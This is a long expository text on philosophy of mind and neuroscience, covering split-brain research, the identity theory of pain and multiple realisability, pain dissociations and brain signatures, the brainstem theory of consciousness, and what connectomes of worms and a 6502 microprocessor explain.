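Yair Pinto of the University of Amsterdam and colleagues challenged the textbook account in *Split brain Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). They tested two patients, DDC and DDV, whose scans confirmed that surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*, describes five experiments with similar designs. A shape or picture appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the patient had to locate it, identify it or compare it with another, answering aloud or with the left or right hand.

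These two patients could report something on the left by speaking or by using the right hand, which split-brain patients cannot do according to the textbooks. Wherever a picture appeared, they knew that it was there and did well above chance at reporting its location, orientation and identity, however they answered. This was also true when they said they were confident, which Pinto's group treated as a sign of conscious perception. Yet they could not compare things on opposite sides of the screen. Neuroskeptic reports in *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?* that both patients said they saw the whole visual field and controlled their whole body, and that neither noticed anyone else in their head. Pinto's group concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious subject.

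Volz and colleagues offer three other explanations, including cross-cueing, in which activity in one hemisphere leads to a small movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, that gives the other a clue. A patient called L.B. could name digits from 2 to 9 flashed on his left, but he took longer for larger digits. He admitted that he counted silently until a number "stood out". Another is that deeper connections carry rough information about where things are.

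Each hemisphere also has some control over the hand on its own side. When the patient J.W. saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, he drew a bow and arrow with his left hand, as if he had combined the two words. But when researchers showed him "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, never a hot dog. Each hemisphere had apparently controlled the hand in turn.

Pinto's group replied that their patients pointed just as quickly with the hand that should have been at a disadvantage, which would be surprising if they were relying on cues. Volz and colleagues answered that the patients had had many years of practice, and that Pinto's group published no reaction times for the spoken answers, where a delay like L.B.'s might have shown up. The two sides also disagree about the results. In Pinto's summary, the patients could recognise what a picture was however they responded,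 but Volz and colleagues say that in the crucial condition they could report only where it was. The difference matters because a twitch of the eyes can easily reveal a location but is much less useful for conveying which of many objects someone has seen.

Even if Pinto's results are right, they show that a split-brain patient is one subject only if we assume that two subjects could not coordinate their answers so well. De Haan and colleagues, who include both Pinto and Volz, agree that the evidence cannot yet settle the matter. They suggest asking a patient to choose freely among four options and to signal the choice by imagining something, such as a particular movement, while a scanner records activity in each hemisphere separately. If the scans regularly showed different choices in the two hemispheres, it would be hard to maintain that one person had made one choice. A determined defender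 of the one-mind view could still say that one of the choices was unconscious.

### A patient with one centimetre left

In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), Santander, Bekir and colleagues used fMRI to measure how closely activity in the two hemispheres was synchronized in a new group of patients at rest. Petrova (2025) reports in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* that they compared six patients with 100 healthy adults. Four patients had no callosum left intact, one had about 62% of it, and a man called BT had about 10%, a strip one centimetre wide at the back. BT's surgeon had meant to cut the whole callosum but stopped because an artery was becoming congested, according to Fernandez (2025) in *New findings in split-brain science*.

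Anatomists associate the back of the callosum with vision, so the researchers expected BT to have trouble with touch and language, but he had none. His hemispheres were about as well coordinated as those of healthy people, while the four patients with complete cuts had lost most of this coordination. The team suspects that BT's brain rerouted signals through the remaining strip during the six years after his operation.

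Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared BT's behaviour with that of three patients with complete cuts, NR, TJ and LJ. These are the numbers of correct answers on tasks that required information to cross between the hemispheres:

| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers the experimenter is holding up on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
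| Feel a touch on one hand and show the same place on the other | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

When the touch and the response involved the same hand, TJ got all 26 right. She also struggled to arrange coloured blocks with her right hand and said something was wrong with her vision, but she then copied most of the patterns quickly with her left.

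Bekir and colleagues think these results confirm the classic account against Pinto. TJ's result of four out of thirty is hard to reconcile with a patient who can respond to anything with either hand. NR's results are less clear. He named three of the five objects in his left hand and followed most spoken instructions with that hand. Five trials are too few to establish that he was guessing. Bekir's three patients had also had their operations only six months to three years earlier, whereas Pinto's had had theirs decades earlier. Both teams could be right if patients gradually learn to compensate for the cut.

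Michael Miller, a senior member of the team, suggests that a connection at the back of the brain may be all that a unified consciousness needs. However, the tests measured access unity, and BT's success does not show how many subjects there are in patients who fail. Theories of consciousness conflict on this. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts work as a whole, implies that a complete cut leaves two conscious systems. *An information integration theory of consciousness* shows this with a simplified model. De Haan and colleagues think the theory of consciousness as broadcasting implies the same, because each hemisphere has its own frontal region to broadcast from. Recurrent processing theory does not make consciousness depend on such integration, so a single mind could survive the cut. Split-brain patients would be an excellent test of these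 theories if anyone had an independent way to count subjects, but at present people are more likely to rely on a theory to count them.

*Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* bears on whether a hemisphere can support consciousness on its own. It examines 26 people whose surgeons had disconnected a damaged hemisphere from the rest of the nervous system but left it in the skull. These isolated hemispheres still showed a pattern of activity that researchers link to introspection. The researchers consider this pattern necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so the finding doesn't establish whether an isolated hemisphere is conscious.

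### What a dualist can still say

Churchland counts split-brain patients among the most dramatic evidence that the mind depends on the brain. In *What is Neurophilosophy and How Did Neurophilosophy Get Started?*, she asks why cutting the callosum would confine knowledge and experience to one hemisphere if mental states were not brain states. She accepts Gazzaniga's view that consciousness can split, but her argument does not depend on it. Even Pinto's patients could no longer compare two shapes on opposite sides of a screen, and a dualist has to explain how surgically cutting some nerve fibres removed that mental ability.

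The result is especially a problem for Descartes, who wrote of his mind that "I cannot distinguish in myself any parts" and inferred that it could not be material, because everything material has parts. If surgery can turn one mind into two, his premise is false. If Pinto is right, the premise might survive, but a mind that sees two shapes and cannot tell whether they match is less unified than Descartes supposed.

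A dualist can reply that the soul uses the brain as an instrument, so brain damage leaves the soul badly informed, like a pilot with broken dials. This is a reasonable account of blindness, but it works less well here, because the patient can respond correctly to each shape yet cannot compare them. A pilot who can read two dials can say whether they show the same number. The dualist could add that the brain does the comparing, but each task assigned to the brain leaves less for the soul to do.

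John Eccles, a Nobel-winning neuroscientist and a dualist, held that the self-conscious mind deals directly only with the speaking hemisphere. On this view, what a patient does with the left hand in these experiments is automatic. But Nagel argued that a person who had lost the use of the left hemisphere could still be conscious, so Eccles would have to say that the soul can switch hemispheres when necessary. Another dualist might say that the patient now has two souls, but would then have to explain where the second came from and why it appeared during surgery.

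The easiest reply for a dualist is to give up souls and say, as a dualist could about Parvizi's stimulation experiment, that brain activity causes experience but is not identical to it. Dividing the activity could then divide the experience, so the split-brain results do not count against this view. But this dualism predicts nothing about the patients that physicalism doesn't also predict. Churchland's evidence is therefore strong against a soul that does a person's thinking, but much weaker against the view that experience is something beyond brain activity.

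### Can a hemisphere see?

Max Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a philosopher, object to the way most people describe these experiments. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) they accuse many neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", which is applying to a part of an animal a word that makes sense only of the whole animal. An aeroplane flies, but its engines do not, even though it could not fly without them. In the same way, they argue, a person sees, knows and decides, but a brain or a hemisphere does not. They think calling a hemisphere blind or ignorant makes as little sense as saying that it sees or knows, because people learn and apply these words based on what whole human beings and similar creatures do.

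Researchers still attribute to a hemisphere what a patient says. Bekir and colleagues write of their patient TJ that "her disconnected speaking left hemisphere repeatedly insisted she felt nothing" when they put an object in her left hand. Bennett and Hacker would say that TJ insisted, since hemispheres cannot insist on anything. One can report the results and the mechanism in full their way. TJ could show with her left thumb where someone had touched her left hand, but she could not name an object she held in it and said that she felt nothing there. Signals from that hand go mainly to the right hemisphere, the left controls her speech, and a surgeon has cut the main connection between them.

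Daniel Dennett and John Searle replied to Bennett and Hacker at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in 2005, and the exchange was published two years later as *Neuroscience and Philosophy*. Dennett agreed that it is a mistake to attribute beliefs in the full sense to part of a brain, and pointed out that he had distinguished between persons and their parts in 1969. But he thought that some parts do things so similar to guessing or deciding that scientists may extend those words to them. Scientists explain a clever system by dividing it into less clever ones, until they reach parts so simple that a machine could replace them. On this view, how far the words can be extended is an empirical question. A disconnected right hemisphere, which can support matching, remembering and choosing with the left hand, is a much better candidate for such descriptions than a single neuron.

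Searle argued that Bennett and Hacker confuse the evidence for a mental state with the state itself. We judge whether people are in pain by how they behave, but the pain is not the behaviour, and Searle held that it occurs in the brain. Even if only a person can properly be said to see, the seeing may still be a process inside the person's head. A neuroscientist can then ask where that process happens, and whether a split-brain patient has one such process or two.

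The objection has some force against the argument for two minds. Someone who reports that the right hemisphere knew about the spoon while the left did not has already described two knowers, which comes close to assuming two minds. But adopting Bennett and Hacker's rule also settles the question in advance, in favor of one. If only a whole human being can see or know, there is one subject in every split-brain patient, whatever the experiments show. People developed their ways of talking about seeing and knowing without having met anyone like TJ. They could keep the rule and call her one person with an unusual set of abilities. Or they could change it, as physicists changed the meaning of "atom", if counting two subjects explained what she does better than counting one.

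## Pain and the claim that mental states are brain states

A dualist can accept the split-brain results and still say that brain activity causes experience without being identical to it. In the 1950s the philosophers U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart argued that the two are identical. According to their identity theory, having a sensation is a process in the brain, much as lightning is a discharge of electricity.

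### Sensations, lightning and the Morning Star

Place, in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), offered the identity as a reasonable scientific hypothesis that nobody could dismiss on logical grounds alone. He was not claiming that words for sensations mean anything about brains. As Place pointed out, people can describe their sensations without knowing that brain processes exist, and there is nothing self-contradictory in saying that someone is in pain while nothing is going on in his brain. But people could also talk about lightning before they knew about electric charge, and lightning was a motion of charges all along. (Saul Kripke later objected that a true identity could not have failed to hold.)

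Place then had to explain when two sets of observations are observations of one process rather than of two correlated processes. The tides are correlated with the Moon's motion, but the two are separate processes. Lightning is an electric discharge, and the theory of electric discharge explains why people see a flash. Place proposed that we can likewise identify a sensation with a brain process if the process explains what the person reports when introspecting.

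In *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), Smart answered the objection that a peasant can talk about his aches without knowing any neurophysiology. He imagined a nation of late risers who often talk about the Evening Star but have never seen the Morning Star. They are still talking about the Morning Star, because both names refer to Venus.

Smart himself accepted the identity for its simplicity. He found it unbelievable that physics could in principle explain everything except sensations. Sensations would then be "nomological danglers", a phrase he took from Herbert Feigl for things attached to the rest of nature by special laws that explain nothing else. He admitted that no experiment could decide between his theory and a dualism on which experiences merely accompany brain processes. He compared that dualism to the idea that the world began in 4004 BC with the fossils already in the rocks,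 which is also consistent with all the evidence. His linking premise, that we should prefer the simpler explanation, was therefore much the same as Churchland's.

Behaviourists, who dominated psychology at the time, avoided danglers in another way, by treating talk of sensations as talk about how people are disposed to behave. Speaks (2006), in *Smart's defense of the identity theory*, explains that Smart rejected this because an after-image, unlike perhaps a pain, does not dispose people to do anything in particular. The philosopher Thomas Polger, in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, credits Smart with defending a theory that treated sensations as both real and physical when this was unfashionable.

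### What C-fibres do

Later philosophers adopted "pain is the firing of C-fibres" as the stock example of the theory. The example is physiologically wrong, partly because C-fibres are outside the brain. They are nerve fibres, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, that run from the skin, muscles and internal organs to the spinal cord. They have no myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up conduction, so their signals travel at only about a metre per second.

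A stubbed toe also excites A-delta fibres, which have a thin sheath and conduct at roughly 5 to 30 metres per second. If the toe is a metre from the spinal cord, their signals arrive within a fifth of a second, and C-fibre signals arrive after about a second. This is why a sharp pain comes first and a dull, burning one follows. If pain were identical to C-fibre firing, the first, sharp sensation would not count as pain.

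C-fibres also fire when nothing hurts. Some respond to warmth, to substances that cause itching or to gentle stroking. If an anaesthetist blocks a nerve in the thigh, C-fibres in an injured foot can go on firing while the patient feels nothing. Conversely, a stroke in the thalamus can cause lasting pain even though nothing is injuring the body.

The philosopher Roland Puccetti complained about this in 1977, in a note called *The Great C-Fiber Myth*. The usual defence is that "C-fibres" is only a placeholder for whatever neuroscientists eventually find. That is fair, but the placeholder encourages people to expect a single, simple thing. It also blurs a distinction that pain researchers need, between pain and nociception, which is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli. Devor, in *Consciousness and Pain*, says that a response to a harmful stimulus without consciousness is nociception,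 not pain. According to the journal editorial *Pain* (2016), even specialists often use "nociception", "pain signals" and "pain" as if they meant much the same.

### Putnam's octopus

A better choice of nerve fibre would not have helped against Hilary Putnam, whose paper *Psychological Predicates* (1967) turned many philosophers against the identity theory. His argument from multiple realisability goes roughly as follows:

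1. If pain is a kind of brain state, then there is some physical and chemical state that every creature in pain is in, and that no creature is in without being in pain.
2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all be in pain, and so perhaps could beings from other planets.
3. The brains of these creatures differ so much that they very probably share no such state.
4. Pain is therefore very probably not a kind of brain state.

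Putnam added that the argument does not depend on pain, because the identity theory would fail if even one psychological state, such as hunger, had different physical bases in a mammal and an octopus.

He proposed instead that pain is a functional state, meaning one defined by what typically causes it, what it does and how it interacts with other states. On this view, called functionalism, pain is roughly whatever state is caused by bodily damage and makes a creature distressed, protective of the injured part and eager for relief. A functionalist can still be a physicalist, because some physical process has to play this role in each creature, though it need not be the same process in all of them.

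Putnam was certain that octopuses feel pain, though the evidence at the time was thin. Stronger evidence came in 2021, when the biologist Robyn Crook reported that octopuses injected with dilute acetic acid later avoided a chamber they had liked if they had been in it while the acid stung. They also came to prefer a chamber in which she had numbed the injection site. A reflex would not explain this, because the octopuses were choosing between places later on. This is about as strong as behavioural evidence of pain gets in an animal so unlike us.

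One objection to functionalism is that it attributes minds to too many things. In 1978 Ned Block asked readers to imagine that everyone in China has a two-way radio and plays the part of one neuron, so that for an hour the whole population has the functional organisation of a human mind. If that mind would be in pain, a functionalist has to say that the population as a whole is in pain, even if no individual citizen is. Most people find this absurd. It is unclear how much weight their reaction deserves, because 86 billion cells exchanging chemicals don't seem capable of pain either.

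The same disagreement now arises over AI. *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi, 2026) concludes that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, partly because on some theories consciousness depends on what a system is made of. In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Fleming (2026) objects that the paper counts anything a system does as intelligence, so that no ability an AI displayed could ever be evidence that it was conscious. He thinks it is an empirical question whether abilities such as monitoring one's own thinking need biological detail, and he sees no reason to suspect that only consciousness needs it. But if the material affected experience without affecting behaviour, tests of ability would not detect this.

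### How finely to compare

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale attacked the third step of Putnam's argument, accusing philosophers of comparing mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Putnam counts a person's pain and an octopus's pain as the same state, however differently the two creatures respond to it, but he counts their brain states as different because their brains are built differently. A fair comparison would use the same level of detail for both. The person and the octopus would then have two kinds of pain and two kinds of brain state if compared finely, and perhaps one of each if compared coarsely.

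Neuroscientists ignore many fine differences when they compare brains. In 1909 the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann published maps of the cortex based on its cell types and layers. He gave corresponding areas the same number in humans and other mammals. No two human brains match in every detail, but nobody concludes from this that two people can never be in the same brain state.

Bechtel and Mundale are right that a physical difference does not by itself amount to multiple realisation. But they do not show that a coarse neural category covers both people and octopuses. An octopus has no cortex, about two thirds of its neurons are in its arms, and its last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago. A description loose enough to fit both nervous systems might be something like "activity that results from damage and leads to self-protection", but that is a functional description,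 which Putnam could accept.

In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Lawrence Shapiro try to say which differences matter. A steel corkscrew and an otherwise identical aluminium one, they argue, are not two ways of being a corkscrew, because the metal makes no difference to how they remove a cork. For multiple realisation, in their view, two things must belong to the same kind according to one science and to different kinds according to another. The features that separate them in the second science must be the ones that let each do its job. The difference must also be greater than the ordinary variation among members of the kind.

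Their test rules out some famous examples. Mriganka Sur's laboratory rerouted nerve fibres in newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to what would normally become the auditory cortex, and the animals used it to see. The rewired cortex developed an arrangement of cells like the visual cortex's, but less orderly, and the ferrets saw less sharply with it. So although this looks like vision with a different physical basis, it fits the idea that the same ability needs the same sort of mechanism.

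Other examples seem to pass the test. Owls and gerbils both locate a sound partly by how much sooner it reaches the nearer ear. In a barn owl, nerve fibres of graded length delay the signals from the two ears, and the direction of the sound determines which neurons receive both signals at once. Gerbils seem to rely on precisely timed inhibition and on how strongly whole groups of neurons respond. The two animals therefore do the same job by different mechanisms.

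Multiple realisation therefore probably happens, though less often than philosophers used to assume. Putnam's third step is still unconfirmed, because nobody can run the test on pain until its mechanism is better understood in people, let alone in octopuses.

An identity theorist can be wrong that pain is the same physical state in every species and still keep most of the theory. David Lewis replied to Putnam that pain might be one physical state in humans and another in octopuses, just as the Churchlands say temperature is one thing in a gas and another in a plasma. This more modest theory still requires pain to be one kind of brain state in humans.

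### Pain that does not hurt

Patients on morphine sometimes say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. If these reports are accurate, the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness might be separate processes that usually occur together.

In 1997, Pierre Rainville and colleagues used hypnosis to vary the unpleasantness of pain separately from its intensity. Volunteers put a hand in painfully hot water, at 47 °C, while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains. The experimenters suggested under hypnosis that the pain was becoming more or less unpleasant. Ratings of unpleasantness changed accordingly, while ratings of intensity stayed about the same. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, changed with the unpleasantness ratings, but activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which maps touch on the body, did not. When the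 group later used suggestions about intensity, activity in the somatosensory cortex did change. The unpleasantness changed too, as one would expect if people mind a pain largely because of how strong it is.

In 1999, Markus Ploner and colleagues described a man who showed the reverse pattern after a stroke in the somatosensory areas of the right hemisphere. When they directed brief laser pulses at his left hand, he reported a clearly unpleasant feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder and wanted to avoid it. He could not say what it was like, and he rejected every word on a list that included "hot", "burning" and "pain".

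In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients with pain asymbolia, who could recognise a painful stimulus and tell sharp from dull but did not pull away. Some smiled or laughed. All six had damage to the insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside each hemisphere. The philosopher Nikola Grahek took such patients to have the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness. Colin Klein disagrees, because that would not explain why Berthier's patients also failed to react to threatening gestures, which cause no pain. He suggests that they had stopped caring about their bodies in the way that normally makes pain matter.

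These cases make the anatomy look simpler than it is. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, mentions a patient reported in 2015 who could still fully feel and react to pain despite extensive damage to the areas researchers most often connect with it, including the insula on both sides and the anterior cingulate. Asymbolia therefore cannot be explained simply by saying that the insula is where pain becomes unpleasant.

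The drug evidence is mixed too. Richard Gracely and colleagues gave volunteers fentanyl, an opioid like morphine, and shocked their teeth. The drug lowered their ratings of how intense the sensations were but not of how unpleasant they were, the opposite of what doctors' anecdotes about morphine suggest. The hypnosis results and the stroke patient are better evidence than those anecdotes that the two components of pain can be separated.

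### Reading pain from a scan

If pain is a brain state, a scanner might be able to detect it. Tor Wager and colleagues came close in 2013, in fMRI studies with 114 participants. They trained a computer program on scans of people receiving heat of various strengths to produce a weighted pattern of activity across the brain, which they called the neurologic pain signature. Using this signature in a new group, they correctly identified 93% of the painful cases and mistook 7% of the merely warm ones for painful. They also compared two scans of the same person, one taken during painful heat and one while the person looked at a photograph of a former partner who had recently rejected them, and could tell which was the heat scan 95% of the time. A strong opioid reduced the signature response.

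These numbers are impressive for brief, controlled heat on healthy volunteers, but the signature measures what people feel less well when something other than the stimulus changes their pain. In 2018, Matthias Zunhammer and colleagues pooled data from 603 participants in 20 placebo studies. The placebos moderately reduced the pain that people reported but hardly changed the signature. Either the placebos worked on parts of the brain that the signature leaves out, or people partly changed what they said they felt. Both explanations are a problem for anyone who wants to use the scan to overrule a person's own report.

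Tim Salomons and colleagues raised a different doubt in 2016, when they scanned two people born unable to feel pain and found that pricking them produced the usual activity in the brain areas known as the pain matrix. Much of that activity may therefore reflect an intense or attention-grabbing stimulus rather than pain. *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness...* (Starr, 2026) reproduces scans in which the pattern for pain looks much like those for touch, hearing and vision.

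Even a brain signature that matched pain perfectly would show only a correlation. Wager's program was trained on people's own ratings of their pain, so we can trust it only as far as we trust those ratings. To conclude that the pattern is the pain, we would also need Place's further step, an account of how that brain activity explains what people feel and say.

### One thing, several or none

The standard scientific definition describes pain as a sensory and emotional experience. Taken strictly, it implies that people with asymbolia are not in pain, even though they say they are. If either component alone were enough, the man who had the stroke would count as having been in pain, but he rejected that word for what he felt.

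Daniel Dennett argued in 1978 that no choice of this kind will work, because the ordinary idea of pain is incoherent. People believe both that pain is awful by its nature and that nobody can be mistaken about being in pain. A patient on morphine who sincerely reports a pain that he doesn't mind is a counterexample to one belief or the other. Dennett concluded that nothing real could fit the whole idea.

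That is a good argument for giving up one of the beliefs, but a weaker one for giving up the concept of pain. Chemists could drop phlogiston because they had posited it to explain burning, whereas pain is one of the things pain researchers are trying to explain. They also still rely on people's reports of it, as Wager did.

Jennifer Corns takes a more moderate position in *The Complex Reality of Pain* (2020). She thinks each episode of pain involves its own mixture of many mechanisms, so scientists will find few useful generalisations about pain as such and should study the mechanisms instead. But she would keep the word "pain" for everyday life, where it works well. Jewellers likewise still use the word "jade", although it turned out to name two different minerals and mineralogists do not need it.

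Her view fits the dissociations better than either extreme, and it is compatible with much of what Smart wanted. Each component of pain might still be a brain process, but no single process would correspond to the word "pain", so we could no longer equate one mental state with one neural state.

### The brainstem proposal

The insula, the anterior cingulate and the somatosensory areas are all parts of the cortex. The neuroscientists Marshall Devor of the Hebrew University and Mark Baron of Harvard think that pain is not felt in the cortex at all. According to Dolan, they proposed in a 2026 theoretical paper in *The Neuroscientist* that "raw sentience", the bare feeling of being a conscious self, arises in the brainstem, which connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord.

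Their main argument is that stimulating the cortex with electrodes hardly ever hurts, even though stimulating the visual cortex makes people see flashes and stimulating the auditory cortex makes them hear sounds. Devor (2007) had already written in *Pain, cortex, and consciousness* that widespread epileptic activity in the cortex does not cause pain and that cortical damage does not abolish it. In the abstract of an earlier paper, *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem rather than in the cerebral cortex?*, the pair note that epileptic patients rarely have painful auras, the sensations that come before a seizure.

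Electrical stimulation of the cortex rarely causes pain. In 2012, Laure Mazzola and colleagues reviewed 4,160 stimulations in 164 epilepsy patients and found that only 1.4% were painful. But those few were concentrated in the posterior insula and the cortex next to it, which is hard to explain if the cortex has no part in producing the feeling. Pain may also require activity in several areas at once, which a single electrode would seldom produce. Sgourdou (2022) defends a view of this sort in *The Consciousness of Pain*, arguing that felt pain depends on the interaction between the cortex and the thalamus.

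Devor and Baron give a reason why pain should differ from the other senses. Recognising a face takes an enormous amount of processing, which the cortex is good at, but a signal that something is damaging the body needs almost none. *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* (2025) suggests that pain's message, fight or flee, is available at the first connection in the central nervous system, that raw consciousness began with pain, and that the cortex started supplying that consciousness with more elaborate material much later.

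They also draw on work with anaesthetics. Tiny amounts of general anaesthetic injected into one small area of a rat's brainstem make the animal profoundly unresponsive, although doctors usually assume that these drugs work by damping activity throughout the brain until the cortex can no longer sustain experience. Ibraheem, Vaso and colleagues (2025) add in *Loss-of-consciousness* that rodents with damage to this area become relatively insensitive to the same anaesthetics given in the ordinary way.

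This shows that the area can switch off consciousness, or at least responsiveness, but not that consciousness is located there. Baron and Devor (2023) themselves say, in *From molecule to oblivion*, that the area produces the various effects of anaesthesia in distant places, through dedicated pathways. A defender of the cortex can say that one of those places is the cortex. According to Cottier (2026), in *Have we been looking for consciousness in the wrong place?*, nearly everyone agrees that damage to certain parts of the brainstem ends consciousness. The disagreement is over whether the structures below the cortex only enable the cortex to produce consciousness or can sustain a basic consciousness by themselves.

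The most direct evidence on that question comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born with most or all of the cortex missing. Doctors often classify them as being in a vegetative state, yet some respond to familiar people, show preferences and behave as if they felt joy or pain. As Starr points out, behaviour alone cannot establish that they feel anything, and many of these children have some cortex left. People need the cortex to say that something hurts, so no one will ever get a report of pain from a brainstem working on its own. Devor and Baron need the linking premise that the children's behaviour is an expression of feeling rather than a set of elaborate reflexes. We accept a similar premise about newborn babies, but partly because they have a cortex.

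This matters in practice. *When does consciousness arise* (2026), another paper that places the origin of feeling below the cortex, suggests that a primitive kind of feeling may begin in the last three months of pregnancy, and discusses the implications for fetal pain and the care of newborns.

If Devor and Baron are right, the identity theory would be more plausible than it has been since 1967. The brainstem has a similar plan in a wide range of vertebrates, so a mammal and a reptile in pain might well share a kind of brain state, as Bechtel and Mundale would expect. Octopuses are invertebrates and have no such brainstem. If Crook's octopuses were in pain, something else was producing it, and that one exception would be enough for Putnam's argument against the identity theory.

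## Worm, fly and microchip: what a complete wiring diagram explains

The disputes about split-brain patients and pain relied on patchy brain evidence, which came from a few unusual patients and from scans that blur together the activity of huge numbers of neurons. One might hope that a complete map of a brain would settle such disputes. Biologists now have complete maps of the nervous systems of a worm and a fly, so we can check how much a map explains.

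### The worm's 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and most adults are hermaphrodites with 302 neurons each. In 1986, the year of Churchland's *Neurophilosophy*, John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the worm's wiring diagram, or connectome, a record of which neurons connect to which. They traced it from electron-microscope images of very thin slices. Most of the connections are synapses, where one neuron releases a chemical that affects the next, and the worm has roughly 10,000 synapses. The 1986 diagram had a large gap in the nerve cord. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, which set out to complete it, describes a wiring diagram as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but perhaps not sufficient.

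Biologists used the diagram to work out particular circuits, such as the one that makes a worm back away from a touch on the head. But more than thirty years later, nobody could use it to predict how the whole nervous system produces behaviour, according to *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how well the worm's wiring diagram predicts the signals between its neurons. They engineered worms so that they could switch on a single neuron with light and see which others became active. In 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of those in the head. They then simulated the same experiment, using the wiring diagram to calculate how each signal should spread.

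Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to influence each other, and pairs predicted from the wiring to respond strongly tended to do so. But the predicted sizes of the responses were less accurate than predicting the same average response for every pair. Their R², a measure of fit, was below 0, the score for predicting the average. Perfect predictions would score 1.

One reason is that the diagram does not show how strong a connection is, or reliably show whether it excites or inhibits. When the team fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements, the predictions improved but were still poor. Neurons can also communicate without synapses, by releasing small molecules called neuropeptides that drift to other cells. A neuron called RID has only a few weak connections, yet switching it on activated three types of neuron that, based on the wiring, should not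 have responded. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, these responses were weak or absent. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of this second network, which is dense and has several little-studied neurons among its hubs.

The effect of one neuron on another also varied from trial to trial and sometimes changed from excitation to inhibition. Randi and colleagues suspect that changes in the worm's internal state and differences between individuals are responsible. Their worms were held still and were sluggish even when free to move, so signals may spread differently in a healthy, crawling worm. The simulation also relied on assumptions about how quickly neurons respond, but the result for RID doesn't depend on the simulation, because RID's wired connections to those neurons are indirect and vary from worm to worm.

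More recent models do better on parts of the system. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core group of neurons involved in crawling. Without any stimulus, the simulated network settles into a state that favours moving forwards, as earlier research suggested the real network does.

Someone who thinks complete data would be enough can reasonably reply that the worm's data were incomplete, because the diagram left out connection strengths, neuropeptides and changing states. A fair test would need a system that researchers know everything about.

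### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the standard methods of neuroscience on an old computer chip, the MOS 6502. It was the processor of the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's game console. Others had already photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring. Because engineers know exactly what a transistor does, this was enough to simulate the chip perfectly. Jonas and Kording could record all 3,510 transistors at once and disable any of them. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviour, and checked whether the methods would lead to what engineers already know about the chip.

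They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 186 were necessary for just one game. Each of these does a small, general job, such as part of an addition, that happened to matter while only one game was starting up. Someone who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some of them were the Donkey Kong transistors.

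The same caution applies to the dairy farmer who could no longer recognise faces. Even if recognising faces depends partly on its own processes, as starting Donkey Kong does, that would not show that the part his stroke damaged was specifically for faces, though people often conclude that it was.

Neuroscientists also study what a neuron is tuned to, meaning which stimuli make it fire most. Jonas and Kording counted a transistor as firing whenever it switched on, and found some that were strongly tuned to the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. None of the five transistors they present was directly involved in setting that brightness. They suspect the tuning arose because both the brightness and the transistors' activity differed between stages of the game.

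Analyzing the wiring gave better results. A program designed to sort neurons into types by their connections divided the transistors into groups, some of which matched real roles, such as storing a value between ticks of the chip's clock. But the groups did not reveal how the chip computes, and they did not correspond to physically different types of transistor, since the chip has only one.

When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over whole regions, roughly as fMRI does, they found rhythms much like those in a brain, but in the chip these rhythms are only by-products of its calculations. They also used Granger causality, a statistical method that tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers, where the chip keeps numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. But when the chip was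 running the game Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

### Is a brain enough like a chip?

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains are very different from processors. The human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, which behave partly at random, and undamaged areas can sometimes take over from damaged ones. But differences like these mostly make a brain harder to understand than a chip.

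A more serious problem is that Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ in the program on the cartridge. The chip can run any program, so nobody should expect its transistors to be specialised for either game. But brains, as Churchland pointed out, change their structure as they learn, so a part of the brain could become specialised for faces.

Neuroscientists also choose their tasks more carefully. Rainville used hypnosis to change how unpleasant a pain was while its intensity stayed about the same, whereas Jonas and Kording watched a chip start a game, which involves many operations at once. They agree that the lesions would have meant more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, but reply that a task that uses only one aspect of the brain is extremely difficult to find. They also say that knowing processors contain circuits for adding would have helped, because they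 could then have searched for one.

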